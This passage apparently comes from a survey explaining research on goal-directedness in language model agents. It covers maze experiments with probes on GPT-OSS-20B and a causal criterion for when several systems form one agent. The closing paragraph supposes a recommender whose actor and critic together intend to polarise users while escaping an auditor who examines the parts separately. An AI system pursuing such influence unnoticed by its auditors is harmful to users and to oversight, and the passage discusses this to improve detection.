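*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with an analysis of the model's internals. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate mazes on square grids of 7 to 15 cells a side. The model was given the whole maze as text and moved one cell at a time. In the mazes also used for the internal analysis, the share of optimal moves fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

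Another experiment comes close to a guarantee test. In one maze, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, so that the key was no longer needed, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This is good evidence that the model had mostly been fetching the key to get through the door. It was still somewhat drawn to the key, since 75% of its non-optimal moves in the open maze went towards it. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys matter in games.

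The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict information from a network's internal activity, to find out how the model represented the maze. The best type of probe identified the contents of about 70% of cells from activity recorded before the model began to reason. On average, it placed both the model's position and the goal within two cells of their true locations. The researchers then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were correct.

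Averaged over the mazes, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on the decoded map. When a model moves the wrong way because it represents the goal in the wrong place, its behaviour may be as directed at the goal as that of a model that finds it.

The evidence is only suggestive. With only four possible moves, some of the matches will be coincidences, and for most grid sizes and densities the true maze explained the model's moves better overall than the decoded map did. The probes also show only that the information is present, which doesn't establish that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues replaced internal activity to make the model act as if its own position or the goal had moved, its choices changed only if they altered all the layers at once, at certain points in the text. Changing single layers at the kind of text positions where the probes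 had read the map had no effect.

After the model had reasoned, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%, but the accuracy of decoding its next move rose from 42% to 66%. A probe may therefore detect a goal at one stage of the model's work and miss it at another. None of these probes distinguishes a means from a by-product.

### When several systems count as one agent

All these measures require someone to decide first which system to measure. The answer may not be obvious when several programs work together, as with the forecaster whose separate publishing code chose between self-fulfilling forecasts. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioural criterion. They start from a detailed causal model of all the parts, then look for a simpler model in which the group is a single decision-maker. The group counts as one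 agent if two conditions hold:

1. The simpler model gives the same results as the detailed one, both normally and under corresponding interventions.
2. In the simpler model, the group always responds to its circumstances in the way that is best for some utility function.

Anything with a constant utility function meets the second condition, since all its choices are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour also changes with its circumstances.

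In practice the match may be approximate. One simulation had five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. When the citizens' preferences were changed, treating each country as one agent reduced the error in predicting the results of median voting by 88.6%, compared with assuming that nothing would change. Under a system that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others, the reduction was 95.0%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the prediction was 9.3% worse than assuming no change, so there was little reason to treat those countries as agents. As with MEG, a good fit shows that a utility function predicts the group's choices. Finding out which effects the group aims at still requires applying a test for intention to the simpler model.

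The path criterion requires a path from the decision through the effect to the agent's utility, and its result can reverse depending on whether a system is modelled as a whole or as separate parts. Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, with the objective of predicting accurately, and the actor chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The actor's utility depends on the prediction, not on what its action does to the world, and the critic's choice of predictions doesn't itself change the world. Taken separately, neither part has an incentive to influence the world.

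Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for a single step, the actor and critic together form one agent that maximises the actual reward. In this single-agent model, a path leads from the action through the state of the world to the reward. An auditor who examined a recommender's actor and critic separately could therefore conclude that neither intends to polarise users, and miss that the whole system might intend to.
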